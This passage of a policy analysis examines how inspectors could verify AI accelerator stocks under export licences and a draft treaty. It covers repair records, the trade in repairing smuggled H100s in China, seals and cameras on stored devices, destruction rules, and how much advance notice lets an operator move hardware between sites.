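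A baseline from the same accelerator model, at the same age and under similar use, would be much more informative. If inspectors knew that a site normally had 90 replacements a year, random variation would usually keep the total between about 70 and 110, and a jump to 500 would need explaining. But an operator could still report 16 false failures, the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored group, without making the total look unusual. To catch small diversions, inspectors must match each reported failure to a receipt. Failure rates mainly help them decide which operators' receipts to check first.

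The baseline also needs regular updating. TweakTown, citing figures that the trade publication Warranty Week took from Nvidia's public accounts, reports that Nvidia paid $81 million in warranty claims in 2024 and $894 million in 2025. The claims rate rose from 0.17% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth. An inspector can't derive the failure rate of an H100 from these figures, because they measure claims as a share of revenue rather than of devices and combine gaming cards with data-centre products. But the increase suggests that a failure rate measured on last year's hardware could be badly wrong for this year's.

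Inspectors also need to estimate how many devices should be away for repair on the day they visit. If repairs take 30 days, 90 returns a year would leave about seven devices out at any time, while 1,800 would leave about 148. An operator that lists 400 as away should be able to show either an unusually high number of failures or very slow repairs. Slow repairs are plausible for new products. In a cluster of about 2,000 early-production accelerators, *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair time depended mainly on outside servicing schedules. Dates recorded by the carrier and repairer would show how long each device had been away.

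### The repair trade in China

Repair records can also provide evidence of undeclared accelerators. For example, two companies in Shenzhen told Reuters that they were among about a dozen small companies repairing advanced Nvidia accelerators, and that they worked mostly on H100s. Reuters reported this in July 2025 in *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

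The United States banned sales of the H100 to China in September 2022, before the chip launched, so a steady supply of broken H100s there is hard to explain without smuggling. The repair companies also handled A100s, but Nvidia had sold that model for more than two years before the same ban, so a broken A100 in China may have arrived legally. Official tenders had also shown the Chinese government and military buying banned Nvidia chips.

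One company, whose owners had repaired gaming cards for 15 years, began working on AI accelerators in late 2024. It said it could repair up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other moved from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 and said it could repair up to 200 a month. The work included diagnosing faulty memory and circuit boards, repairing fans and replacing broken parts. The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the second charged about a tenth of the original selling price.

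The repair trade is good evidence that restricted accelerators were present in large numbers, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many were smuggled, because the estimate depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. At full capacity the two companies would repair 8,400 a year. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before needing repair, which would imply a stock of about 17,000 to 42,000. At the 9.1% fault rate from Llama 3, the same number of repairs would imply about 92,000, and at a 0.45% replacement rate nearly 1.9 million. The repair figures are also uncertain, since the companies gave their maximum capacity, not audited totals, and some customers may have brought in legally bought A100s or the same device twice.

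The repair trade also weakens one of Nvidia's arguments. A spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Lack of support does raise costs, because Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, while elsewhere it usually replaces defective GPUs under warranty. But customers were paying for repairs. Even at 20,000 yuan each, repairing all eight accelerators in an older server would cost 160,000 yuan, while a server with eight newer B200s cost more than 3 million yuan in China. Export enforcers therefore shouldn't assume that smuggled accelerators will go out of use the first time they break.

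If US officials could see the serial numbers of the devices that repairers handle, they could ask Nvidia who originally bought each one and begin tracing how it reached China. They have little access to these numbers. Repairing the devices is legal in China, and the repair companies spoke anonymously because they didn't want attention from either government. Under a treaty that included China, repair workshops would be sensible places to inspect, since they receive devices from many owners and have to identify each one to return it to the right customer.

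### What manufacturers could disclose

Manufacturers and operators have commercial reasons to keep repair records private. High failure rates could put off buyers, and the number of returns from one customer could help a competitor estimate the size of that customer's fleet. Even researchers writing about failures withhold totals. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a failure-prediction system on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. It states that only confirmed faults lead to repair or return, but withholds as confidential the total number of memory failures of the kind the system predicts.

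To check one operator, inspectors could send the manufacturer the serial numbers of the devices that the operator says it returned and ask whether each one arrived, when, and what happened to it. They wouldn't need the manufacturer's whole database, and the reply would reveal nothing about other customers. A government could make the operator's consent to this disclosure a condition of its export licence, so that the manufacturer wouldn't have to decide during an investigation whether to break a confidentiality agreement.

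The manufacturer could also send inspectors a list of overdue returns, where it shipped a replacement but never received the faulty accelerator. These accelerators might still work. The list would be short, and the operator couldn't remove an entry by editing its own register.

Publishing a searchable list of serial numbers would be unwise, even if companies replaced each number with a hash, a code calculated from it. Serial numbers usually follow a pattern, so an outsider could hash all the likely numbers and compare the results with the list. Private queries through BIS or an international inspectorate, with a record of who asked about which devices, would be safer.

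To judge reported losses, inspectors need manufacturers to disclose failure and replacement rates for each model, grouped by age. Companies already publish warranty totals without naming customers. Warranty Week (2026) reports that AMD, whose products include accelerators, had warranty claims equal to 0.69% of product sales in 2025, up from 0.43% in 2024. A company-wide figure is too broad, but a manufacturer could give inspectors a range, such as 0.5% to 1% a year for H100s in their third year. The manufacturer should count replacements separately from faults that a restart or minor repair fixed, and exclude models with so few owners that the figure would identify one of them.

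Some records will be missing because a repairer has closed, a warranty has expired or a foreign company refuses to answer. Inspectors should keep a device with missing records on the list of unverified equipment, even if the operator's explanation is plausible. One missing receipt among 90 repairs probably means very little, but if many are missing, inspectors should ask to see every device that the operator still claims to have, starting with the spares and the faulty ones.

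## Stored, switched-off, broken and scrapped accelerators

An inspector who asks to see an operator's spare accelerators may find a warehouse full of sealed boxes. The devices inside draw no power, give off no heat, and can't attest, respond to location queries or log their activity. The latest electronic evidence about each one therefore dates from when someone last switched it on, which for a new device may have been at the factory.

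Boxed accelerators also take up little space and need no special cooling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre running 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres and has to shed roughly 10 megawatts of heat. Its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building, which helps analysts spot it in satellite images. In storage, the same accelerators are 1,250 boxed servers. If each box covers one square metre and staff stack them three high, they occupy about 420 square metres, the area of a basketball court.

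Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million accelerators worldwide may be unaccounted for. Satellite images and electricity records might reveal some of them if they are running in large groups, but not if they are in storage.

### Why honest operators hold large stocks

Some operators now receive accelerators faster than they can find electricity for them, so a full warehouse isn't suspicious in itself. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. He said Microsoft was short of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power ready to receive the chips.

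More recent reports suggest even larger stocks. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, October 2026) described a $5 billion backlog of servers that data centres didn't have the electricity to run. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) adds that Amazon is allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some sites aren't ready for them. If each accelerator costs $50,000, including its share of the rack, the $5 billion backlog would contain about 100,000 accelerators.

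Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, lists slow permits and shortages of equipment and labour among the causes of the delays. 卜's Chinese summary of that column, *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, puts the assets that AI companies own but haven't yet brought into use at nearly $350 billion, though this includes more than accelerators. In Santa Clara, California, where a lack of power was keeping new data centres from opening, the local utility didn't expect to finish upgrading its system until 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

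A dishonest operator can use the same explanation, so inspectors should ask which building each batch is for and when that building will have power. Large cloud companies usually buy servers only months before a data centre opens, according to 卜. If a batch has been in its boxes for two years, the operator should be able to show what caused the delay.

### Five kinds of non-operating equipment

Accelerators can be out of use for five main reasons, and different evidence supports each.

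| Kind | Where it should be | Evidence that fits | What would look wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awaiting installation | In factory packaging in a warehouse | A delivery record, and a named building with a date for its power supply | The boxes stay in storage after the building opens |
| Spare | In a storeroom near the hall | A stock in proportion to past failures, and a record of each withdrawal | The operator holds hundreds of spares and never uses them |
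| Switched off by rule | In its rack, or removed and under seal | The order to switch it off, meter readings and intact seals | The equipment is warm, or has new cables |
| Faulty | On a repair bench or a marked shelf | Error logs from before the failure, and an open repair case | The device works, or nobody has tried to repair it |
| Retired | In a locked cage until sale or destruction | A retirement record, then a buyer's receipt or a destruction certificate | The only evidence is an entry in the company's accounts |

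Inspectors can easily check the stock of spares against past use. If an operator replaces 90 accelerators a year and keeps 2,000 spares, it has enough for 22 years, far longer than the hardware will be worth running. The operator is probably keeping most of them for another purpose and should declare them accordingly.

Retired devices often still work. 卜 reports that the research firm BloombergNEF has suggested companies short of power could replace older chips in existing data centres with newer, more efficient ones. A company that did this would have thousands of working accelerators with nowhere to run them.

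A device can also be in perfect condition after its owner has written its value down to zero. Epoch AI adjusts its estimates of chip production for stock that companies wrote down after export controls left it stranded. A write-down records a loss of value, so inspectors shouldn't accept it as evidence that the hardware was destroyed.

### Testing boxed accelerators

Counting sealed cartons is the least intrusive check. Two people can count 1,250 in a morning and will notice if many are missing, but they can't tell whether a sealed carton contains a server or is empty.

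Weighing a sample takes a little longer. An eight-accelerator H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so an empty carton would be obvious. An accurate scale might also reveal missing accelerator modules if the inspectors knew exactly what a complete server weighed. An operator could defeat the test by adding a few kilograms of scrap metal.

X-ray equipment could show whether the case contains eight modules without anyone having to open the packaging. Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain former missile factories and, in some cases, X-ray them. But a missile is much easier to recognise by its size and shape than an accelerator. An X-ray of a server might not distinguish an H100 from an older module of similar construction, and it wouldn't show whether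 either one worked.

If inspectors open the carton and the server, they can compare the module serial numbers with the register and check for missing parts and signs of repair. This would catch most crude replicas, but a dead module with a convincing label could pass. Opening the server also burdens the operator, because somebody has to repack it, and careless handling or static electricity can damage it.

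Switching the device on is the most demanding test, and the only one that allows attestation. An H100 module needs a compatible board with power, cooling and a host computer to run. Inspectors could bring their own server with empty slots for the sampled modules, which would also mean they didn't have to trust the operator's software. A full eight-module server can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary wall socket supplies. A complete GB200 NVL72 rack needs around 120 kilowatts and liquid cooling, so inspectors would have to test it tray by tray or wait until the operator installed it.

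If fitting, attesting and removing a module takes half an hour, two technicians working in parallel can test 32 modules in an eight-hour day. Testing that many from a store of 400 gives them about a 97% chance of finding at least one false module if 40 are false, but only about a 57% chance if 10 are.

A successful attestation shows that a device works, but a failure to start doesn't prove that it is broken. An operator could disable a good module by removing a small component, declare it faulty, and put the component back after the inspection. To find out whether an accelerator is really broken, an inspector would have to send it to an independent repairer, who might find only that one part was missing.

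### Seals, tags and cameras

These checks are slow, so inspectors need a way to keep the results valid after they leave. The IAEA calls this maintaining continuity of knowledge, and its approach to used reactor fuel is a good model for boxed accelerators.

When a power station loads used fuel into a storage cask, IAEA inspectors identify and count the fuel assemblies before the operator closes the lid, because looking inside afterwards is very difficult. They then seal the cask, and on later visits they check the seal instead of the fuel. For casks like these, the IAEA normally relies on two independent safeguards, such as two different kinds of seal, so that a single fault or trick can't defeat both.

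The IAEA's traditional seal is a loop of wire with its ends locked inside a small metal cap. Before issuing the cap, the agency photographs the random scratches on its inner surface. An inspector later cuts the seal off and sends it to a laboratory, which compares the scratches with the photograph. Someone who opened the container and fitted a new cap would have to reproduce the scratches. Electronic seals send pulses of light around a fibre-optic loop and record the time of every interruption. They suit a store that staff have to enter, because inspectors can compare each opening with the operator's log.

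The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in use worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. If a company stored 100,000 accelerators in boxed eight-device servers, sealing each box would take 12,500 seals, more than half the IAEA's total. If the accelerators were in 72-device racks, sealing each rack would take about 1,390. Inspectors could instead seal the door of a locked cage around the whole stock, but they would have to recheck much more equipment whenever somebody opened it. One large cage therefore makes sense for devices that will wait a year for a power connection, while spares need smaller sealed containers because technicians may take one out every few days.

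A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, while a tag identifies the object itself. US researchers developed an arms-control tag made of clear resin with reflective particles suspended in it. The particles settle at random, and photographs under several lights record a pattern that is extremely hard to copy. Inspectors could put a spot of this resin across the joint between an accelerator's circuit board and its heat sink, where it would identify the module and crack if somebody took the module apart. This would be particularly useful for dead devices, which can't attest. The resin would have to withstand heat if the module later went into service.

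Both methods preserve only what inspectors established when they applied them. If inspectors had sealed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case without opening them, they would have found the seals intact on every later visit, even though the servers were fake. Inspectors also have to examine the whole container, because a thief may be able to unscrew the hinges without touching the seal.

Cameras cover the space around sealed equipment, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 of them. Avellar and Grunewald describe its current system, which keeps each camera in a housing that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. For accelerators, they recommend placing every camera within view of another, so that the second camera records anyone who interferes with the first. They also suggest adding laser scanners that monitor a virtual boundary around the equipment, so that a forger would have to fake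 the video and the scanner readings at the same time.

If removing a server from the cage takes at least 15 minutes, one picture every five minutes should catch it, so the cameras don't have to record continuously. Each camera would take about 26,000 pictures in 90 days, nearly all of them identical, and software can pick out the ones that differ.

If a forklift accidentally breaks a seal or a power cut stops a camera, inspectors can no longer be sure that the contents are the same, so they have to repeat some of the original checks. If a second seal stayed intact or a camera kept working, they may be able to recheck only a small sample.

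### Proving that devices are switched off

A rule might let an operator keep its accelerators but not run them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes this as a fallback. If inspectors can't be confident that devices aren't doing prohibited work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must continually verify that they stay off. This could last for years, because Scher and colleagues think reliable monitoring built into the chips may take another two to five years to develop.

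Scher and Thiergart consider a shutdown one of the easier things to verify, and expect that states could arrange it within a year. In the simplest case, the operator disconnects a whole data centre from the grid and its backup generators. Inspectors can confirm this from outside, using electricity readings, knowledge of the generators on site and possibly thermal images. But disconnecting the data centre also stops everything else in the building, which may include computers that a hospital or bank depends on.

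The operator could instead unplug only the accelerators, but inspectors would then find it harder to detect cheating from outside. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities, draw about 11 kilowatts. In a building that uses 2 megawatts for other computers, this is about half a per cent of the total, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Inspectors would need meters on the supply to each rack, which should read zero. The draft treaty would make this easier by asking states to avoid keeping accelerators in the same facilities as unrelated computers.

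Accelerators also depend on racks, cooling and network connections, so an operator can visibly put them out of use in many ways. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator stacking its chips on a table, where a camera could quickly confirm that none of them was running. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar use of cameras in Iraq, where the United Nations installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to check for prohibited tests.

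The more thoroughly an operator dismantles a cluster, the longer it will take to restart. The following are rough estimates for 10,000 H100s.

| State | Work needed before use | Likely time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched off in racks, cables attached | Restore power, start the servers and test the network | Hours to a few days |
| In racks, but inspectors hold the power and network cables | Obtain new cables and connect them | Days to weeks |
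| Modules removed from servers | Refit every module and test the servers | Two weeks or more |
| Boxed, with a powered building ready | Unpack, install, connect and test | Several weeks |
| Boxed, with no powered building | Find or build a site and connect it to the grid | Months to years |

The estimate for removed modules is about 13 working days, based on 50 technicians each taking half an hour per module. A well-prepared company might install boxed equipment faster than estimated in the table. In 2024, xAI reported that it began training 19 days after the first rack arrived at its Memphis data centre.

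Once restarted, 10,000 H100s at half their rated speed would need only 2.3 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run. An operator could restart a switched-off hall, break the limit and switch everything off again within a working week. Quarterly visits would be too infrequent to prevent this, so the draft requires continual verification. If the modules are in a sealed cage, inspectors have about two weeks to notice the broken seal and respond.

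Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when all the accelerators are in one facility, the operator can cut their power from a single point. The operator can also restore power from there unless inspectors lock or remove the switch.

### Why the draft treaty counts broken accelerators as working

Under Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken, defective, surplus and retired accelerators "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the treaty's technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. Operators need oversight to destroy devices and permission to salvage or resell components.

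The main advantage of counting broken accelerators is that operators gain nothing by lying about a device's condition. If broken accelerators dropped out of the count, an operator could disable 500 good ones, declare them dead and repair them later. The bench test can't reliably tell dead devices from disabled ones, so a rule that depended on the difference would be very hard to enforce. The ban on salvage deals with a related problem, since a repairer can build one working module from the parts of two broken ones.

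However, the rule lets broken accelerators stand in for missing ones. An operator that sold a working H100 could buy a dead one cheaply, give it the missing device's serial number and leave it on the repair shelf. Inspectors would find the device present and, because the register listed it as faulty, would expect it to fail attestation. They therefore have to check the identity of faulty devices at least as carefully as that of working ones. A resin tag applied while the accelerator still worked would help considerably.

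Storing broken devices would cost a large operator little. Even at the highest fault rate in Meta's published data, a fleet of 20,000 accelerators would produce about 1,800 broken devices a year, which would fit in a modest storeroom. Retiring a whole generation would take more space, but the draft doesn't require the operator to destroy devices that still work. Sales between member states are presumed approved if the technical body tracks them, so the operator could sell old accelerators to another monitored facility.

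Repairs would be more awkward because the draft requires at least 14 days' notice before any planned transfer, and the technical body has to approve it. An operator that gave notice only when a replacement arrived from Nvidia would return the faulty device at least four days after the ten-day deadline. To meet the deadline, either the operator would have to give notice as soon as it diagnosed the fault, or the technical body would have to give standing approval for returns to known repair centres.

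Small owners could have a worse problem. Suppose a university has 16 H100s, the limit for an unmonitored group, and buys a replacement when one fails. The broken device still counts, so the university now has 17 and must move the whole group into a declared facility. To avoid this, it would have to get the broken one destroyed, or send it away with approval, before the new one arrived. A short grace period for one-for-one replacements would be a sensible amendment.

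The ban on salvage also raises the cost of repairs, because independent workshops often take parts from broken equipment. The technical body could allow workshops to reuse fans, heat sinks and power components, which aren't scarce, and keep the ban on salvaging processors and memory.

### What destruction has to achieve

The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to a future annex. Any approved method must prevent the operator from recovering the processor or the high-bandwidth memory, which are the hardest parts to obtain elsewhere. Snapping the circuit board or drilling through one corner isn't enough if both survive.

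Shredding an accelerator prevents reuse of its parts if the pieces are small enough. An H100's processor is nearly 3 centimetres across, and each memory stack beside it is about 1 centimetre across. An industrial shredder that produces 2-centimetre fragments would usually break the processor but could leave some memory stacks whole. Removing a stack and bonding it into a new product would be difficult, but a state with its own chip-packaging industry might try. The US National Security Agency requires solid-state drives that have held classified data to be ground into particles of 2 millimetres or less. Grinding accelerators to the same size would leave no usable parts, and a refiner could still recover the copper and gold.

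Identifying a device before destruction is harder than destroying it. An operator might hand over 500 replicas, or 500 obsolete processors in relabelled modules, and collect destruction certificates for accelerators it has secretly kept. An inspector who misses a replica in storage may catch it the next year, but can't correct a mistake about a device that has been destroyed. Inspectors should therefore check every device, rather than a sample, before destruction.

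Accelerators that still work should attest one last time. For those that no longer work, inspectors can remove the heat sink and examine the markings on the processor package, compare the tag or serial number with earlier records, and ask the manufacturer whether its repair data agree. If this takes ten minutes per device, one inspector could check 4,000 retired accelerators in about 83 working days.

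The inspector then has to watch each module go into the shredder, because a worker could otherwise swap it on the way. Scher and colleagues note that US meat plants can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site, and a destruction plant could follow a similar rule. The certificate should list each serial number, the method, the date and the people present. The inspector should send it directly to whoever maintains the register, so the operator can't add serial numbers afterwards.

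### How missile treaties treated weapons in storage

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had to set rules for missiles that were in storage, under repair or awaiting destruction. Negotiators called these missiles "non-deployed", meaning that they weren't in or on a launcher. The rules depended on how quickly and secretly the owner could put one into use.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, set no overall limit on spare missiles for underground silos or submarines. A spare missile had little military use without a launcher, and silos are fixed and visible from space. An owner could keep the missile when it removed a silo from the count, but it had to blow up the silo or dig it out and leave the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could see it.

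Missiles for mobile launchers were a greater concern because the launchers could be moved, hidden and perhaps reloaded. START I allowed each side no more than 250 such missiles in non-deployed status. Each carried a unique identifier, and the owner could generally remove one from its declared inventory only by launching it or destroying it under agreed procedures.

New START, which replaced that treaty in 2011 and expired in February 2026, set no numerical limit on non-deployed missiles of any kind, but it required both sides to give each one a unique identifier, keep it at a declared type of facility and report its movements. Each side could carry out up to eight inspections a year at sites that held only non-deployed equipment. Baker found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START.

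A boxed accelerator needs a powered data centre to run, much as a spare missile needs a launcher to be fired. When power is scarce, an agreement could therefore follow New START and limit only the accelerators in use, while requiring those in storage to be registered and inspected. This would suit companies with large backlogs of uninstalled accelerators, because the draft by Scher and colleagues requires them to keep even unopened boxes in monitored facilities.

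However, data centres are less conspicuous than missile silos. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100s can run in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which makes accelerators more like mobile missiles. A limit on stored devices would therefore be safer than registration alone, at least for an agreement meant to stop small groups as well as large ones.

The treaties also differed from the draft on salvage. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, including non-deployed ones, while inspectors from the other side watched. Before destroying a missile, the owner could remove and keep its nuclear warhead and guidance system. The treaty was meant to eliminate a class of missiles, and neither part could fly without a missile. A similar exemption for accelerators would let the operator keep the processor and memory, which are the parts the rules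 are meant to control.

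## Advance notice and the movement of hardware

Operators can move accelerators to another building between inspections, or after an inspection is announced but before the inspectors arrive. An honest operator uses this notice period to arrange escorts, move customers' work off the servers that inspectors may open, and enter last week's repairs in the register. A dishonest operator can use it to forge labels and delivery notes, or to set out dummy servers, as smugglers allegedly did in the Super Micro case. It can also bring in real accelerators from another site, which would be harder to detect than dummies because they work and can pass attestation.

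### One stock, two sites

A company declares 10,000 accelerators, with 5,000 at site A and 5,000 at site B, four hours away by road. It has secretly sold 5,000 of them and keeps the rest at A. Inspectors visit A on a Monday and count 5,000. The company then drives those devices to B, where the inspectors count them again the following Monday. Both counts match the declaration, although half the declared devices are gone.

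The trick fails if two teams count both sites on the same day. However the company divides its stock between them, the two totals will add up to 5,000.

A single team can also expose the fraud by reading serial numbers if the register assigns each number to a site. Devices moved from A are still listed at A, so the inspectors will find a mismatch the first time they read one at B. If the register lists the company's 10,000 numbers without sites, every number at B will be on the list and the inspectors may suspect nothing.

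The company could try to prepare the register for this. If it lists the same 5,000 numbers at both sites, a search for duplicates will find them before inspectors travel. If it invents 5,000 numbers for B, they won't appear in the manufacturer's shipping records. Its best choice is to list the real numbers of the devices it sold, but then it must relabel the devices that arrive from A. Relocation therefore works against inspectors who match identities only if the company also falsifies identifiers.

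| Visits | What inspectors record | What they find | What the company needs to escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A week apart | Totals | 5,000 at each site, as declared | Lorries |
| Same day | Totals | 5,000 devices missing | 5,000 dummies |
| A week apart | Serial numbers | A's numbers at B | Lorries and 5,000 false labels |
| Same day | Serial numbers | 5,000 devices missing | 5,000 dummies with the right labels |
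| A week apart | Attestation | A's keys at B | Lorries, and keys or relayed answers from the sold devices |

One person could replace the stickers on 625 eight-device servers in about 21 hours, at two minutes per server. To relabel the 5,000 modules inside, the company would also have to open every server, and software would still report each module's original number unless someone altered that number too.

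Recording serial numbers helps even without a reliable register. If inspectors write down 122 randomly chosen numbers at site A and another 122 at site B, and the same 5,000 devices were at both sites, they have about a 95% chance of recording at least one device twice.

A real fraud would probably be smaller. Suppose the company has sold only 500 of its 10,000 devices, all from B, and moves 500 devices from A to B after the visit to A to fill the gap. Two teams counting on the same day would have to count both halls accurately to notice that 5% of the total was missing. A single team that read 30 random serial numbers at B would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one device from A. Simultaneous counts are therefore most useful when inspectors don't trust the labels. Otherwise, matching serial numbers takes much less work.

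### How much an operator can move

The notice period limits how much the company can bring to B before inspectors arrive. No published source gives a figure for this, so the following estimate rests on assumptions that favour the company:

- The 5,000 accelerators are in 625 eight-device servers. B has empty racks with power and network cables ready.
- Twenty two-person teams work at each site, in shifts, without a break. A team takes half an hour to remove a server and an hour to install one.
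- The company has 11 lorries and three loading bays at each site. A lorry carries 60 servers and takes half an hour to load and half an hour to unload.
- The drive takes four hours, and nothing breaks or gets lost.
- The servers only have to switch on at B. They don't have to work together as a cluster.

The teams at A need an hour and a half to remove the first 60 servers. After loading, the drive and unloading, installation at B can begin six and a half hours after the warning. The teams then install 20 servers, or 160 accelerators, an hour and finish after about 38 hours.

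Boxed servers move much faster because nobody has to remove or install them. If the company has declared the devices at B as awaiting installation and keeps its real stock in boxes at A, the last lorry is unloaded after six and a half hours.

| Time before inspectors reach B | Running accelerators moved and installed | Boxed accelerators moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 880 | 5,000 |
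| 24 hours | 2,800 | 5,000 |
| 36 hours | 4,720 | 5,000 |
| 48 hours | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Given a week's notice, the company could move the whole running hall with only five teams at each site. With half as many teams as assumed in the table, it would need about three days.

Distance matters most when notice is short. If sites A and B were ten minutes apart, the company could deliver about 2,900 boxed accelerators in two hours. If they were in different countries, customs clearance and flights would probably add at least a day, and both governments would have a record of the shipment.

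Newer equipment could be quicker or slower to move. Only 70 GB200 NVL72 racks would be needed to hold 5,000 accelerators, but each rack weighs well over a tonne, and technicians have to disconnect its liquid cooling before moving it.

The cost of moving the hardware is unlikely to deter anyone. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 5,000 H100s would cost about $156 million. Stopping them for 38 hours would cost $380,000 if each would otherwise have earned $2 an hour.

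Moving a running hall, however, would cut power use at A by about 3.5 megawatts, and the electricity company would have a record of the drop. Moving boxed stock has no effect on the meter, so inspectors would have to look for lorry bookings, gate logs and overtime payments. These records are worth requesting for the days between two visits as well as for the notice period, because a company that expects a visit to B may move its stock as soon as the inspectors leave A.

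### How much notice nuclear inspectors give

IAEA inspectors often have to give more notice than this company would need. The agency's standard agreement requires at least 24 hours for some routine inspections and a week for the rest, according to a presentation by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), which calls such inspections "hardly 'surprising'". The 24-hour rule covers places with the most sensitive material, such as plutonium. For a special inspection, which the IAEA can request when its ordinary information isn't enough, the agreement requires only that it give notice as promptly as possible.

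Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that many states have accepted since the 1990s, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The standard agreement also allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice. A company that might receive such a visit in any week would have to keep its accelerators where it declared them or run a continuing risk of discovery.

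Inspectors who have to cross a border cannot easily arrive without notice, because the host government sees their visas and flight bookings. Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft treaty that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Even if the company learned of the team only when the team landed, it could still move every boxed device in the example in that time. Inspectors who live near the sites would avoid this problem, and local auditors would too if nobody at the audit firm warned the customer.

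The IAEA also uses simultaneous inspections to stop facilities from lending each other material. Inspectors visit two or more facilities in a state at the same time or within a short period. The agency's definition doesn't specify the period in hours, and for accelerators the right interval would depend on the distance between sites. If sites A and B were four hours apart, a team that started at B within four hours of another team finishing at A would arrive before any of A's devices could.

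Inspecting a company's 20 sites simultaneously would take 20 teams, which BIS could not supply. With fewer people, BIS could instead seal the racks or storeroom at site A, or leave one inspector there, until the team has finished at site B. Neither method would stop the company from borrowing accelerators from another firm, but a search across all operators' registers would show that the borrowed devices belonged elsewhere.

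### Freezing movement before inspectors arrive

New START gave the host long notice of an inspection but little warning of its location. The United States or Russia had to announce an inspection at least 32 hours before its team landed. According to the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the team leader could wait until four hours after arrival to name the site. The host then had one hour to restrict movement there. If the team wanted to go straight to a second site, it named that site before completing the first inspection, and the host had to get the team there within 24 hours.

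In the two-site example, this would leave the company almost no time. The inspectors would name B while they were still at A with the 5,000 devices. The freeze would begin at B within an hour, and the first lorry would need at least four hours. If the freeze held, the team could take a full day to reach B without giving the company any advantage.

A freeze for accelerators would have to stop arrivals as well as departures. The missile treaty set upper limits, so its inspectors mainly worried that extra missiles would leave before being counted. An inspector checking an export licence is more worried that devices are missing and that the company might bring in replacements at the last minute. The annex helps with this too, because it let inspectors read the identifier of every spare missile that was at the site when the restrictions began. A data centre could similarly send inspectors a list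 of the serial numbers on site within the first hour, and any device that arrived later would not count.

The freeze should also cover the whole data-centre campus as one site, including its roads and car parks. Under the annex, a road connecting separate parts of a missile facility was not part of the inspection site, and containers on it were exempt until they arrived. If the same rule applied to a campus, an operator could leave loaded lorries on an internal road until the inspectors had gone.

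Somebody has to watch for violations between the notice of an inspection and the team's arrival. The United States and Russia could use satellites, but satellite images don't show what is inside an ordinary lorry. Inspectors could install cameras at the loading bays in advance and review the recordings when they arrive. New START teams carried 100 unique tamper-proof seals, enough to seal the doors and loading bays of a large site during a count.

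Monitors at the exits can stop a large relocation more easily than a small one. Under the INF Treaty, about 30 resident monitors worked outside a missile plant and checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile. Similar monitors at a data centre would easily notice the 11 lorries in the example, but an H100 module fits in a rucksack. To catch an employee carrying out a few modules, guards would have to search bags, which many data centres already do to protect their customers' data.

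The sample also has to stay secret until the inspectors arrive. If the company received the list of 295 devices a day ahead, it could relabel only those and bring them to B in a single lorry. It would have to prepare all 5,000 if the inspectors drew the sample on arrival.

### Repairs, sales and upgrades

Most hardware moves for legitimate reasons, as operators send faulty devices for repair, sell old models and install new ones. If a site with 10,000 accelerators replaces a quarter of them each year, about 2,500 leave and 2,500 arrive, or almost 100 movements a week. Freezing movement for a day or two would delay a few deliveries, which seems tolerable if inspections are rare.

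These movements let a dishonest operator claim that any missing device left yesterday, and inspectors may need days to check. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem at some plants that make reactor fuel. Operators there record their receipts and shipments in a secure electronic "mailbox" and keep each item on site for an agreed period. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare the latest entries with items that should still be there. An operator of accelerators could likewise report each arrival on the same day and keep the device on site for at least a week.

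Operators can also give inspectors advance notice. Under START I, American monitors were continuously present at Russia's mobile-missile plant at Votkinsk. New START replaced them with a requirement that Russia announce each missile at least 48 hours before it left the plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, this gave the United States time to use its own monitoring systems.

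The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It applies its 14-day notice requirement and approval rule to every planned transfer of accelerators, even within a country, and requires that inspectors have the chance to watch. For a transfer between countries, both governments agree on the route, custody and receipt with the treaty's technical body.

This would make the two-site fraud easier to prove. Inspectors would only have to show that lorries had carried accelerators from A to B without approval, not establish which 5,000 devices were at B. The unapproved journey would be a violation even if every label at B was perfect.

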